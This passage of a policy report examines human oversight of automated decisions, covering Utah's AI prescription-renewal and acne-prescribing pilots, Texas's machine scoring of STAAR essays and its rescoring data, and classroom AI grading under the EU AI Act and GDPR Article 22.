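From phase two, the pharmacist would be the only person to approve most renewals before the patient takes the medicine. Her clinical check would matter more, but she would have no more information than before. She can see what her pharmacy has dispensed, so she may notice a new interaction. But she usually can't see kidney test results, so she would be no more able than the software to tell that a dose had become unsafe.

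The pharmacist can see from the label that a renewal came from AI, so she knows a doctor may not have looked at it. She could reasonably spend longer on those prescriptions if the pharmacy gives her the time.

### Malpractice insurance and the company's terms

Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources, but not insurance. A policy can ensure there is money to compensate an injured patient, but it normally pays only if the insured company is legally liable, and it is uncertain whether Doctronic would be.

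Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether a company in Doctronic's position is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor would be, mostly because no one has brought them the question. In her commentary in JAMA Health Forum, she criticised Utah's contract as unclear about the company's accountability for errors that injure patients, according to TechTarget.

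Doctronic's terms of service made this worse. When the AI office reviewed them for its May memo, they said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that using the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but that alone doesn't stop a company from citing terms a patient accepted.

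The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and, for renewals under the pilot, the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and the cap. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment that doctors can be sued for. These changes would remove some of the company's defences, but a patient would still have to persuade a court that the company owed her a doctor's duty of care and had breached it.

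### The FDA's position

Utah can waive its own licensing rules, but not federal law on medical devices. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that the prescribing software falls under the federal definition of a device, but that the FDA had signalled a hands-off approach to AI. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* notes that the agency has deferred to state frameworks in the past and that it declined to comment on the pilot.

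The federal exemption for clinical decision support software would be hard to apply here, because it depends on a professional's ability to review each recommendation independently. In phase one, Doctronic could argue that its doctors have that ability. That argument would be much weaker from phase two, when the software would renew prescriptions before any doctor reviewed them. The company can continue for now while the FDA is silent, but that silence isn't a finding that the software is safe or exempt.

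Aaron wants Utah to suspend and redesign the pilot. He argues that the federal and state checks that normally protect patients are not in use, and that the state could learn little from taking this risk because of poor data collection.

### Acne and the other new pilots

Utah has continued to approve health pilots. One earlier agreement, with Legion Health, also covers renewals. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's software may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. A doctor reviews the first 250 requests, whereas the threshold in Doctronic's agreement is a number of patients.

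Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further than renewals by letting AI issue a first prescription. It covers adults with mild to moderate acne and is limited to eight medicines, all applied to the skin. A patient photographs her face and answers questions about her health. The software then scores the acne, chooses a treatment and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the agreement excludes patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system, and that the company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

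Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. They review the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after they go out, and then check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, according to HealthDay. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second group at about 500 patients. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, even when no clinician wrote it.

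Nolla's software makes a broader and harder decision than Doctronic's, because it handles first prescriptions rather than renewals. No doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, so if the software mistakes another skin condition for acne, there is no earlier diagnosis to check against. But much less is at stake, because an unsuitable acne cream usually causes redness or peeling, while an unsuitable blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed.

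The state also involved the medical board earlier this time. Nolla met with the board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This addresses the board's complaint about being bypassed and puts someone from outside the company in charge of judging the software.

Utah had approved two more companies by early October. August AI plans to renew medicines for people with long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness plans to offer virtual pelvic floor therapy to women. Both need written permission from the state before they reduce human oversight, HealthDay reports. This requirement is a useful safeguard, because reaching a set number of patients doesn't show that the software worked well. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) notes that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human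 review. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health have also signed on to the state's programme.

### Licensing the software

Mello's other concern is "scope creep", where a vendor may change or extend an AI system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Both companies already plan to expand. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once its system has proved safe. Nolla is exploring birth control and would like to treat patients as young as 13. Good results with acne creams would be weak evidence that its software can prescribe contraceptives, which carry a risk of blood clots for some women.

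Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed a licensing framework for AI, with common standards for deciding when a system is ready to practise. According to TechTarget, he argues in Health Affairs that medicine standardised its training to protect patients from unproven practitioners. Utah now negotiates a separate test with each company, so the number of patients in the first phase varies and the agreement with Doctronic has no pass mark. A licence could set the same test for every company and limit each system to a stated scope of practice.

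Medical licensing relies on the person who passed the exam being the one who treats patients. Software can change overnight, and Doctronic plans to update its system regularly and train it on clinical outcomes. A licence for the software would therefore have to cover a particular version, and any update that could affect its decisions would require new tests. If a version proved faulty, the regulator could withdraw it from use for all patients at once.

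## Scoring state exams: Texas

Since December 2023, Texas has let software make the final decision on the scores of most written answers in its state exams, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). A low exam score can put a public school student in a remedial class or delay graduation. The results also determine the A–F ratings of schools and districts. If a school does badly for several years, the state can replace the district's elected board.

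Each reading test has two short written answers and an essay. In spring 2024 students wrote about 9.7 million of these answers, and the state's automated scoring engine gave the final score on 72% of them, according to the Texas Education Agency's technical report *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. People scored the other 28%.

### How the engine assigns a score

The engine's scores are predictions of what human scorers would give. The agency's contractors build it in three steps:

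1. Before the exam, they fit the engine to answers from earlier years that people have already scored.
2. During the exam, people score a random tenth of the new answers.
3. Afterwards, the contractors refit the engine to part of that random sample and use it to score every answer again. They keep back 15% of the data to test it.

The refitting in 2024 used about 2,500 to 8,100 human-scored examples per essay question. The engine measures features such as spelling, grammar and sentence variety, and others related to meaning. It doesn't learn from one student's answer to the next.

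Two people independently score each essay from 0 to 3 for its ideas and from 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar and spelling. The essay's score is the sum of theirs, so the maximum is 10. If their scores differ by more than one point on either part, an expert's score, doubled, replaces theirs.

The engine imitates this procedure with two models, one fitted to the first reader's scores and one to the second's. Each model gives a probability for every possible score, and the engine combines them:

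P(total = s) = Σ P₁(i) · P₂(s − i)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the two models' probabilities, and the sum covers every pair of scores that adds up to s. Suppose that for conventions, the first model gives scores of 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, and the second gives them 10%, 50% and 40%. The engine assigns a total of 3 because its probability is 39% (60% × 40% plus 30% × 50%), slightly higher than the 37% for a total of 2.

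A separate statistical model uses the pattern of these outputs to estimate how likely the engine's score is to match a human's. It ranks answers by this confidence value, and the lowest tenth go to human scorers. A near-tie like the one in the example would probably rank low.

The cutoff is a rank, so it sets how many answers people read but doesn't control how accurate the remaining scores are. If a difficult essay question doubled the engine's mistakes, people would still read only about a tenth of the essays.

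### Which answers people read

Answers reach human scorers by three routes. More than 10% of answers count as low-confidence because the engine ran both before and after it was refitted, and an answer that ranked low in either run was included.

| Reason for human scoring, spring 2024 | Short answers | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Unusual answer or score | 1.6% | 3.7% |
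| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| All human-scored answers | 27.8% | 29.2% |

The human scorers don't see the engine's score, and their score always replaces it. This protects them from automation bias better than the arrangement in Utah, where Doctronic's doctors review a decision the software has already made.

About one essay in ten gets an automatic zero that no person checks. These are mostly essays of eight words or fewer and essays that largely copy the reading passage or the question. Blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", repeated text and answers written mainly in Spanish also get an automatic zero. (People score all the written answers on the Spanish-language version of the test.) In third grade, nearly 16% of essays got an automatic zero.

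The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) said that answers with such codes go to human scorers. According to the later technical report, only answers with three of the nine codes do. Most of the automatic zeros are probably right under the scoring rules, since an eight-word essay can hardly develop an idea. But a student who quotes the passage at length and adds a good paragraph could lose credit for that paragraph without anyone reading it.

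### Confident mistakes

Sending low-confidence answers to people is a form of exception review, and it fails when the engine is wrong but its confidence value is high. Suppose a student writes an excellent essay in an unusual form, and the features the engine measures resemble those of disorganised essays in its training data. If each of the two models gives a 90% probability to a score of 0 for ideas, the combined probability of 0 is 81%. The score is wrong, but the outputs give no sign of the error because the confidence value comes from the same two models that made it.

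Based on the technical report's figures, the engine's score for ideas differed from the human score by more than one point, on a scale of 0 to 6, for about 10% of essays in the random sample and about 17% of those that people read because of low confidence. The confidence value therefore helps identify essays that are harder to score, but many large disagreements remain among the essays not flagged for low confidence.

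If the random sample is typical, the low-confidence group made up about 21% of the essays outside that sample and contained about 37% of the large disagreements. The other 63% of these disagreements would be roughly 157,000 essays, or 8% of the two million or so that kept the engine's score for ideas. These totals exclude the automatic zeros.

Human readers often disagree with each other too, so not all of those 157,000 scores were mistakes. Two people gave the same score for ideas on 60% to 69% of essays, depending on the grade. Each of the engine's models matched its human reader on 60% to 74%.

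The random check corrects such mistakes in the tenth of answers it covers, but for the rest, someone has to ask for a rescore.

### What the rescoring figures show

A parent or school official can ask for a person to rescore an answer, but only the district's testing staff can submit the request. The statewide figures below come from agency data reported by the Texas Tribune, in KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), and from a Dallas Morning News report, in the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

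| Spring reading tests | Requests | Scores raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by late July (28%) |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 (21%) |

The 2024 figure may not be comparable with the others. Dallas told the newspaper that it had requested reviews of more than 4,600 answers that year, more than the statewide total. The two counts may use different units or cover different exams.

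The engine had given the original score in 58% of the cases raised in 2026, and people in the other 42%. That sounds bad for the engine until one considers how many answers each had scored. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests, which implies about 9.6 million written answers. If the engine and the human scorers divided them as they did in 2024, the rates would be:

| Original scorer | Answers scored | Scores raised | Raised per 10,000 answers |
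| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engine | 6.9 million | 7,700 | 11 |
| People | 2.7 million | 5,600 | 21 |

Per answer, the state raised human scores almost twice as often as the engine's. This doesn't show that people score less accurately, because they get the hardest answers. More than half of the answers they scored in 2024 were sent to them because the engine's confidence was low, and human readers also agree with each other less often on such answers. But the 58% figure can't support the claim that the engine is less accurate than people.

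A raised score doesn't always mean that the first one was a mistake. The agency never lowers a score on review, so ordinary disagreement between scorers can only help the student. If two readers differ on 31% to 40% of essays and the second is equally likely to score higher or lower, a second reading would raise about 16% to 20% of scores, which is close to the 21% raised in 2026.

Third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain by chance. ATPE, a Texas teachers' association, reported in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right* that 70% of contested third-grade tests statewide, and 85% of those from Dallas, had by then come back with higher scores. If scorers disagreed only by chance, rescoring a random batch would raise at most half of the scores. The districts had evidently found essays that had been scored too low.

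In the 2024 technical report's random sample of third-grade essays, human readers gave full marks for conventions to 16%, while the engine gave them to 9%. These figures come from a different year and essay question, so they don't explain the 2025 results, but a similar pattern could produce them.

### Contested scores are not a random sample

Districts choose which tests to contest, and they choose differently. Their replies in KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) show how much the results vary:

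- Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City contested 597 tests and 144 scores changed. The rate was 29% in grades 3 to 8 and 8% in high school English.
- Northside used its own statistical model to choose campuses and contested 60 tests from one of them. Three students reached a higher performance level.
- Somerset contested four tests, and three scores went up.

None of these rates applies to the students whose tests nobody contested. A district that contests only obvious mistakes will succeed more often than one that contests every score just below a pass mark, even if the engine scored both districts' essays equally well. The fall in the statewide rate from 28% to 21% may therefore reflect a change in which tests districts submitted.

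The state's preferred statistic is also misleading. Agency officials say that reviews changed the scores of less than 0.5% of written answers, but districts contested only about 2% of reading tests, so the figure would be low even if the engine made many mistakes. The random human check is a much better way to estimate the error rate because its answers aren't picked for looking wrong.

### Who asks for a rescore

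A district pays $50 for each contested test if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. At that price, the roughly 51,000 unsuccessful requests in 2026 would have cost districts about $2.6 million, or about $190 for every score raised. The fee discourages districts from contesting every score, but it means that corrections depend on a district's budget and on how well its staff can predict which scores will change.

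Districts also have their own reasons for choosing which tests to contest. Dallas contested more than 5,100 reading tests in 2026, and 34% of the scores rose. The district estimates that these rescores, together with the state's automatic ones, improved the ratings of five schools. North East, a San Antonio district, contested none after deciding that it wouldn't help scores or school ratings. If a student's higher score would not affect a rating, there may be nobody with a reason to pay for a rescore.

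More than 250 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter school networks filed requests in 2026. A few file many requests. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that Arlington's district filed 4,370 in a single year. Families elsewhere can ask their district to file a request, but they have to know that the procedure exists and suspect that the score is wrong. Parents who work long hours or don't read English well are less likely to do either, and their children may be the ones who most need an accurate score.

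At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 contested scores went up in 2025, and seven students moved from failing to passing. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team. The new scores arrive weeks after the school year ends, so a student may spend part of the summer believing she failed.

Under Texas's House Bill 8, people must rescore certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year, even if no one requests it. The Texas Education Agency started early, with the high school exams of December 2025, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. A person rescores the essay, at no charge, if one more point would move the student up a level. In Northside, this process affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8.

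This is fairer than an appeal, and it uses human time where one point matters most. It still misses a student who lost two points on the essay and needs both. One district told the Tribune that it now uses its own requests for students who are two points short.

State checks can also find mistakes that appeals miss. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported in September that about 27,200 students had received extra credit after an annual review of more than 1.6 million exams, about twice as many as had benefited from requested rescores. The engine had scored none of the answers involved, so returning to human scoring would not have prevented those errors.

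### The Massachusetts error of 2025

Massachusetts also uses software to score essays on its state exams. The software is trained on thousands of human-scored essays, and the contractor then tests it on more of them, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. Essays the software cannot score leave the automated process.

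In 2025 about 1,400 essays in Massachusetts received wrong scores because of what the testing contractor, Cognia, called a temporary technical problem. NBC10 Boston reported that a teacher in Lowell noticed the errors that summer when she read her students' essays alongside their preliminary scores. The state then had the affected essays rescored.

A procedure for essays that software cannot score does not catch essays that it scores wrongly. The teacher could spot the problem because she had the essays, knew what good work looked like at that age and saw the scores before they were final. Her discovery also helped students whose teachers had noticed nothing, because the contractor could look for every essay affected by the same fault. An appeal in Texas normally corrects only one student's score, but the agency could find other students with the same problem if it looked for patterns among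 successful appeals, such as the third-grade results of 2025.

### The case for machine scoring

The agency says scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state expected to need fewer than 2,000 scorers, down from about 6,000 the year before. Late results also hurt students, because schools use them to decide who needs extra teaching.

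Machine scoring may also make written questions affordable. Texas introduced the engine after a redesign that cut the number of multiple-choice questions. If the state had to pay people to score every answer, it might go back to using more multiple-choice questions, which are cheap to score but don't measure students' writing as well.

The engine also passed nearly all of the agency's accuracy tests. On the random sample, its scores agreed with human scores about as closely as human scorers agreed with each other. Its essay scores met the agency's standards for boys and girls, Black, Latino and white students, students from low-income families and students learning English. Critics blamed the engine for a spike in zeros on the first exams it scored, but the agency pointed to other causes, including the number of students retaking the test. In every grade of the spring 2024 sample, the engine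 gave fewer zeros for ideas than human readers did, although that comparison leaves out the automatic zeros.

Matching human agreement is a limited standard, though, because an engine that scores one style of writing too low will do so for every student who writes that way. The agency's comparisons by sex, race, income and language would reveal this only if the style were much more common in one of those groups.

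### England's rule against AI as the sole marker

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, is stricter. In April 2024 it said that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work would not comply with its rules, which require human judgment in marking. It also cited the risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency.

Texas's system would not meet that standard, since no person scores most of the answers. The term "hybrid" describes the exam as a whole, but Ofqual's rule applies to each student's work. An English exam board could still use software to check its human markers, for example by sending an essay to a second person when the engine's score differs sharply from the first marker's. If the engine were confidently wrong, the essay would get an unnecessary second reading, but the student would not lose marks.

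England also has paid reviews of marking, so using human markers doesn't remove the need for appeals. But a mark there can go down as well as up, and a reviewer may change it only to correct a marking error, not because she would have been slightly more generous. A changed mark in England is therefore better evidence of a mistake than a raised score in Texas, though the risk of losing marks may discourage some students with good grounds for a review.

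## Classroom grading and the European rules on automated assessment

In an ordinary classroom, most grading software leaves the final decision to the teacher. She supplies a rubric, which lists what earns points. The software compares each piece of work with the rubric and proposes a score and a comment, which she approves or edits before the student sees them. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes a variant that judges each rubric criterion separately, so teaching assistants can reject one judgment without discarding the rest.

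Agilix Labs (2026), which sells a grading assistant called BusyBee, announced in March that teachers approved 63% of the assistant's suggested grades without edits, up from 48% at launch. The figures come from 3 million pieces of schoolwork. The company presents the increase as a sign that teachers' trust in AI grading is growing.

### What a rising acceptance rate means

Teachers accept more suggestions when the suggestions improve, but also when they check less carefully. Let q be the share of suggestions that a teacher would agree with if she graded the work herself first. Let a be the share of those that she accepts, and b the share of the remaining suggestions that she accepts anyway. The acceptance rate is then

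q·a + (1 − q)·b

The values below are illustrative, and both explanations produce Agilix's figures.

| Situation | q | a | b | Acceptance rate | Accepted, but teacher would have disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | 50% | 90% | 6% | 48% | 3% of all work |
| Later, better suggestions | 68% | 90% | 6% | 63% | 2% of all work |
| Later, less scrutiny | 50% | 90% | 36% | 63% | 18% of all work |

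The rate could also have risen because sceptical teachers stopped using the tool, or because the remaining teachers learned to write clearer rubrics. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliably Score Open-Ended Question Assessments*, researchers refined the rubrics for two medical questions, and GPT-4's agreement with a human expert rose from 55% to 86% on one and from 65% to 74% on the other. Clearer rubrics can therefore improve the suggestions teachers get, even when the software stays the same.

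Agilix could test these explanations by bringing back the launch version for a random share of assignments. If the same teachers now accepted about 63% of its suggestions on similar work, the software's improvement could not explain the rise. Agilix could also measure b directly by planting a few wrong scores and correcting them before students saw them.

Another approach is to compare teachers who see a suggestion with teachers who don't. A registered trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, randomly assigns teachers to receive no AI input, a suggested grade, or a suggested grade with a short explanation. The first group shows how teachers grade unaided. Repeating such a trial a year later, with wrong suggestions included, would show whether teachers had become less careful.

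### Students as the check

Some university courses use AI grades without a teacher approving each one. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* (Heinrich, Baily and colleagues, 2025) describes four courses in which GPT-4 graded about 88% of 3,080 short answers from 271 students. For each question, the instructor graded about ten randomly chosen answers and put them in the prompt with the question and the grading criteria, and GPT-4 graded the rest. The published procedure does not require an instructor to approve each grade, but students could ask for a human regrade, so this was a form of exception review.

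Students requested regrades for 1.41% of answers, or about 43. Only one request had a significant effect, and it stemmed from a person's copy-and-paste error. Answers graded by instructors drew slightly more requests than those graded by GPT-4.

These results suggest that few students felt badly treated, but don't show how often the grading was wrong. No students complained about receiving too many points. A regrade could lower a grade, which probably discouraged students with weaker complaints. Heinrich and colleagues also note that students at this university may rarely contest grades.

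GPT-4 and the instructors also graded different answers, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed. The researchers instead tested how closely a student's score on one answer matched her results on other questions. Overall, the match was about as close for GPT-4 as for the instructors, though it was significantly weaker in two classes and significantly stronger in one.

### Agreement on the same answers

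Studies in which people and software grade the same answers are less encouraging. Libnanews (2026) describes a study by Hasan Fehmi Özdemir, published on 28 October 2026, in which three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek graded mathematical reasoning by 196 students from Şırnak, Turkey. The tools' marks matched the teachers' exactly in only about three cases in ten, and some tools gave credit for reasoning that was not in the answer.

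Teachers also disagree with each other, so this doesn't mean that seven marks in ten were wrong. Researchers therefore often report both exact agreement, the share of identical scores, and adjacent agreement, the share within one point, as defined in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026). In *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts*, which used 2,358 short answers by dental students and a 12-point rubric, DeepSeek-3 matched the human score exactly in 43.3% of cases and came within a point in 62.4%. ChatGPT-4's figures were 35.5% and 44.1%, so more than half of its scores were at least two points off, which is harder to explain as a difference of opinion.

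The tools in the Turkish and dental studies received a rubric but no graded examples, while the political science instructors supplied about ten per question. Examples might have improved agreement in the first two studies. A teacher who uploads a rubric and accepts the default settings is working under conditions closer to those two studies, which had the weaker results.

AI comments may be useful even when AI marks are unreliable. Libnanews also describes an experiment in which 312 students revised an argumentative text after receiving comments from AI, comments from a teacher, or no substantial feedback. AI and teacher comments improved the texts by similar amounts, although students reported more motivation after a teacher's comments. A teacher could reasonably edit the AI's comments and still set the mark herself.

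### Consistency, leniency and bias

A tool that gives the same answer different marks on different days is unfair. Özdemir found that marks varied in this way when he submitted the same work several times. Other tests showed much less variation, and *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* reports high consistency for large models with good prompts.

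An AI tool can make the same grading mistake consistently, so getting the same mark twice may falsely reassure a teacher. In *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation*, Jade (2025) had ChatGPT grade 557 answers in five separate sessions and found little variation between sessions. But ChatGPT's marks averaged 1.34 points lower than human marks on a 10-point scale, and more than 60% of its marks differed from the human mark by more than the acceptable margin for high-stakes assessment.

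Other tools are too generous. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports this for essays. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) found generous marking in one of two sets of comparisons and less clearly in the other. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI's totals for 20 handwritten university exams, each marked out of 20, averaged 0.68 marks higher than the human grader's. Ignoring direction, the average difference was 0.85 marks, which implies that about nine-tenths of the total disagreement favoured the students.

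In that last study, the researchers first reviewed the marks and corrected seven of the AI's and eleven of the human grader's. The published agreement is therefore probably higher than a teacher would see in practice, but the corrections show that the human marks were not a perfect standard.

A school can adjust for a consistent bias by comparing a sample of the tool's marks with its own teachers' marks. The comparison has to use the school's own subject, rubric and software version, because published results differ on the direction of the bias. Ranking students is easier. *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* found that GPT-4 ranked answers as reliably as trained examiners and did not favor long answers or ones written by GPT. But a classroom grade usually depends on how many points an answer deserves, and the evidence on that was less settled.

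Bias against particular groups is harder for a teacher to notice. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes how researchers at the testing organisation ETS compared human and AI scores on more than 13,000 essays. GPT-4o scored the essays about 0.9 points lower than people did on a six-point scale, but about 1.1 points lower when the writer was Asian American. As with biased clinical software, people can detect the extra 0.2-point difference only by comparing results for large groups.

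### How a suggested mark influences the teacher

The best evidence on how teachers respond to a wrong suggestion comes from Greece. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers an exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which of the student's five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. The suggestion was too harsh for some teachers, whose exercise deserved an 8, and too generous for others, whose exercise deserved a 2. The researchers told a random subset of teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague and told the rest that it came from AI.

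| Average distance from the right mark | Suggestion from a colleague | Suggestion from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestion three points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Suggestion three points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who accepted the 5 would have been three points off. On average, teachers corrected only about half of the harsh error and less than half of the generous one, even with the checklist. They left more of the harsh error in place when they thought it came from AI, a difference of 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for teachers' characteristics. The believed source made no significant difference when the suggestion was too generous.

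The experiment had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it can't show how much of the remaining error the suggestion caused. Some teachers may mark weak work generously even without one. The checklist also made the task easier than real grading, where ambiguity and fatigue could lead teachers to rely on the software more, or to examine the work more closely.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the AI effect on harsh marks to teachers' belief in the software's competence. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both situations. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, held higher degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. A school can't assume that the teachers most enthusiastic about using the software will be the best at checking its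 marks.

A student's right to complain partly addresses this weakness, because students have a reason to contest harsh marks. Teachers in the experiment were more likely to leave such marks in place when they came from AI. Nobody has much reason to contest a generous mark, so the student may move on to the next topic without having understood the current one.

Schools can keep an AI's suggested grade from influencing the teacher by having the teacher mark first. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) proposes using GPT as a "second grader" that flags inconsistencies for review. This saves the teacher little time, because she still has to read everything. Vendors sell grading tools mainly to reduce that work, so this design will probably appeal more for final exams than for weekly homework.

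### The AI Act's duties

The European Union's AI Act places its main safety duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these systems, including those intended to evaluate learning outcomes at every level of education. It has no exception for minor assignments, so a tool that proposes homework marks falls into the same category as one that scores a final exam.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. Article 26 requires a school that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

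An edit button meets only part of this requirement. If the tool shows a 5 without listing the rubric criteria the student missed, the teacher can override the mark but has little basis for interpreting it. If the school gives her only ten seconds per essay, she can't properly interpret the mark or override it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a teacher to approve every grade. By contrast, it generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, before anyone acts on it. For grading, a school could therefore have teachers review only exceptions or a sample, if that gave enough oversight for the risk and other laws allowed it.

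These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, schools that want these features have to ask vendors for them.

The act exempts a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only detects departures from earlier decisions and doesn't replace the human assessment. One example in the act's preamble is software that checks a teacher's completed grades against her usual pattern and flags anomalies. The second-grader design resembles this software, but a tool that proposes the mark before the teacher has read the work does not.

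A developer still couldn't rely on the exemption, because it excludes any system that profiles people. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. Marking an identified student's essay may fit that definition.

National rules add further limits. Libnanews reports that a French framework of June 2025 lets teachers use AI to help with marking, for which they remain responsible. Uses that significantly affect students' assessment or school career need human supervision and prior approval from the authorities. Teachers aren't allowed to put personal data into a public AI service, and removing the name from an essay may not be enough, since the content can still identify the student. England's ban on AI as the sole marker covers regulated qualifications, so it doesn't generally prevent classroom use.

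### When a suggested grade is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to grading software. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards.

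One homework mark would rarely be significant enough, but a final grade that denies a student a diploma or a university place probably would be. Coursework is harder to classify because 20 minor marks can together decide the final grade.

Whether an approved grade is "solely" automated depends on what the approval involves. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under these guidelines, routinely applying an automated result without any real influence on it, as a teacher does when approving grades for 30 essays without reading them, does not take the decision outside Article 22.

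Human involvement before an algorithm calculates a grade may not be enough to stop the grade from being an automated decision. In 2020 Ofqual argued that its grading algorithm made no automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff were involved. Teachers had supplied predictions and rankings but could not change the calculated grade. The government withdrew the grades within days of publishing them, so the courts never decided whether Ofqual was right.

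The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

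If a school's teachers approve 98% of the final grades that software suggests, a student who fails could argue that the teachers draw strongly on the suggestions, so the software made the decision. The school has a good reply if its teachers read the work first, because they can then agree with a suggestion without relying on it. A careful teacher would approve 98% of suggestions from a tool that was right 98% of the time.

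The school could also point out that SCHUFA involved two separate organisations, whereas a student can put all her questions to the school. The court worried that a loan applicant would get no explanation from either organisation, because the agency denied making the decision and the lender didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. A student faces much the same problem if the teacher never read the essay and the vendor won't explain how its tool works.

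The better view is that Article 22 doesn't cover a grade that a teacher approved after properly reading the work, however often she agrees with the software. It probably does cover an important grade that she approved without reading the work. Agilix's 63% is therefore weak evidence, because teachers' edits to other students' work don't help a student whose own essay nobody read. Records of whether the teacher opened the essay, and how long she had it open, would be better evidence.

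If Article 22 applies, the school needs one of its exceptions. Consent is a weak basis because a student can hardly refuse the school's grading method, so the school would normally need a law that authorises automated grading and protects students. A free regrade by a teacher who hasn't seen the software's mark would be a sensible safeguard.

### American guidance and teachers' unions

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. States mostly issue guidance on AI in schools and leave grading rules to districts. Washington State's 2024 guidance recommends that people start with their own questions, use AI, and finish with human reflection and edits. Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026. A district could follow Washington's guidance by having teachers approve every suggested grade, but the guidance doesn't specify how closely teachers must read the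 work.

Illinois has a firmer rule for community colleges, a 2025 law that prohibits them from using AI as the only source of instruction in a course but lets teaching staff use it as support. The law guarantees students a human teacher but may still allow AI to grade their work.

The two big teachers' unions accept AI as an aid to teachers but not as a replacement for them. The National Education Association's 2024 policy says nobody should make high-stakes decisions from AI analysis alone. The word "alone" causes the same difficulty as "solely" in Article 22. The American Federation of Teachers wants educators to make educational decisions, and in 2025 it announced a teacher training academy funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

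Unions can also bargain for working conditions that make review possible, such as time to read the work and protection for teachers who override the software. Those terms would help students too, but they are part of an agreement between teachers and their employer, so a student who doubts her grade would still need her own right to have it reviewed.

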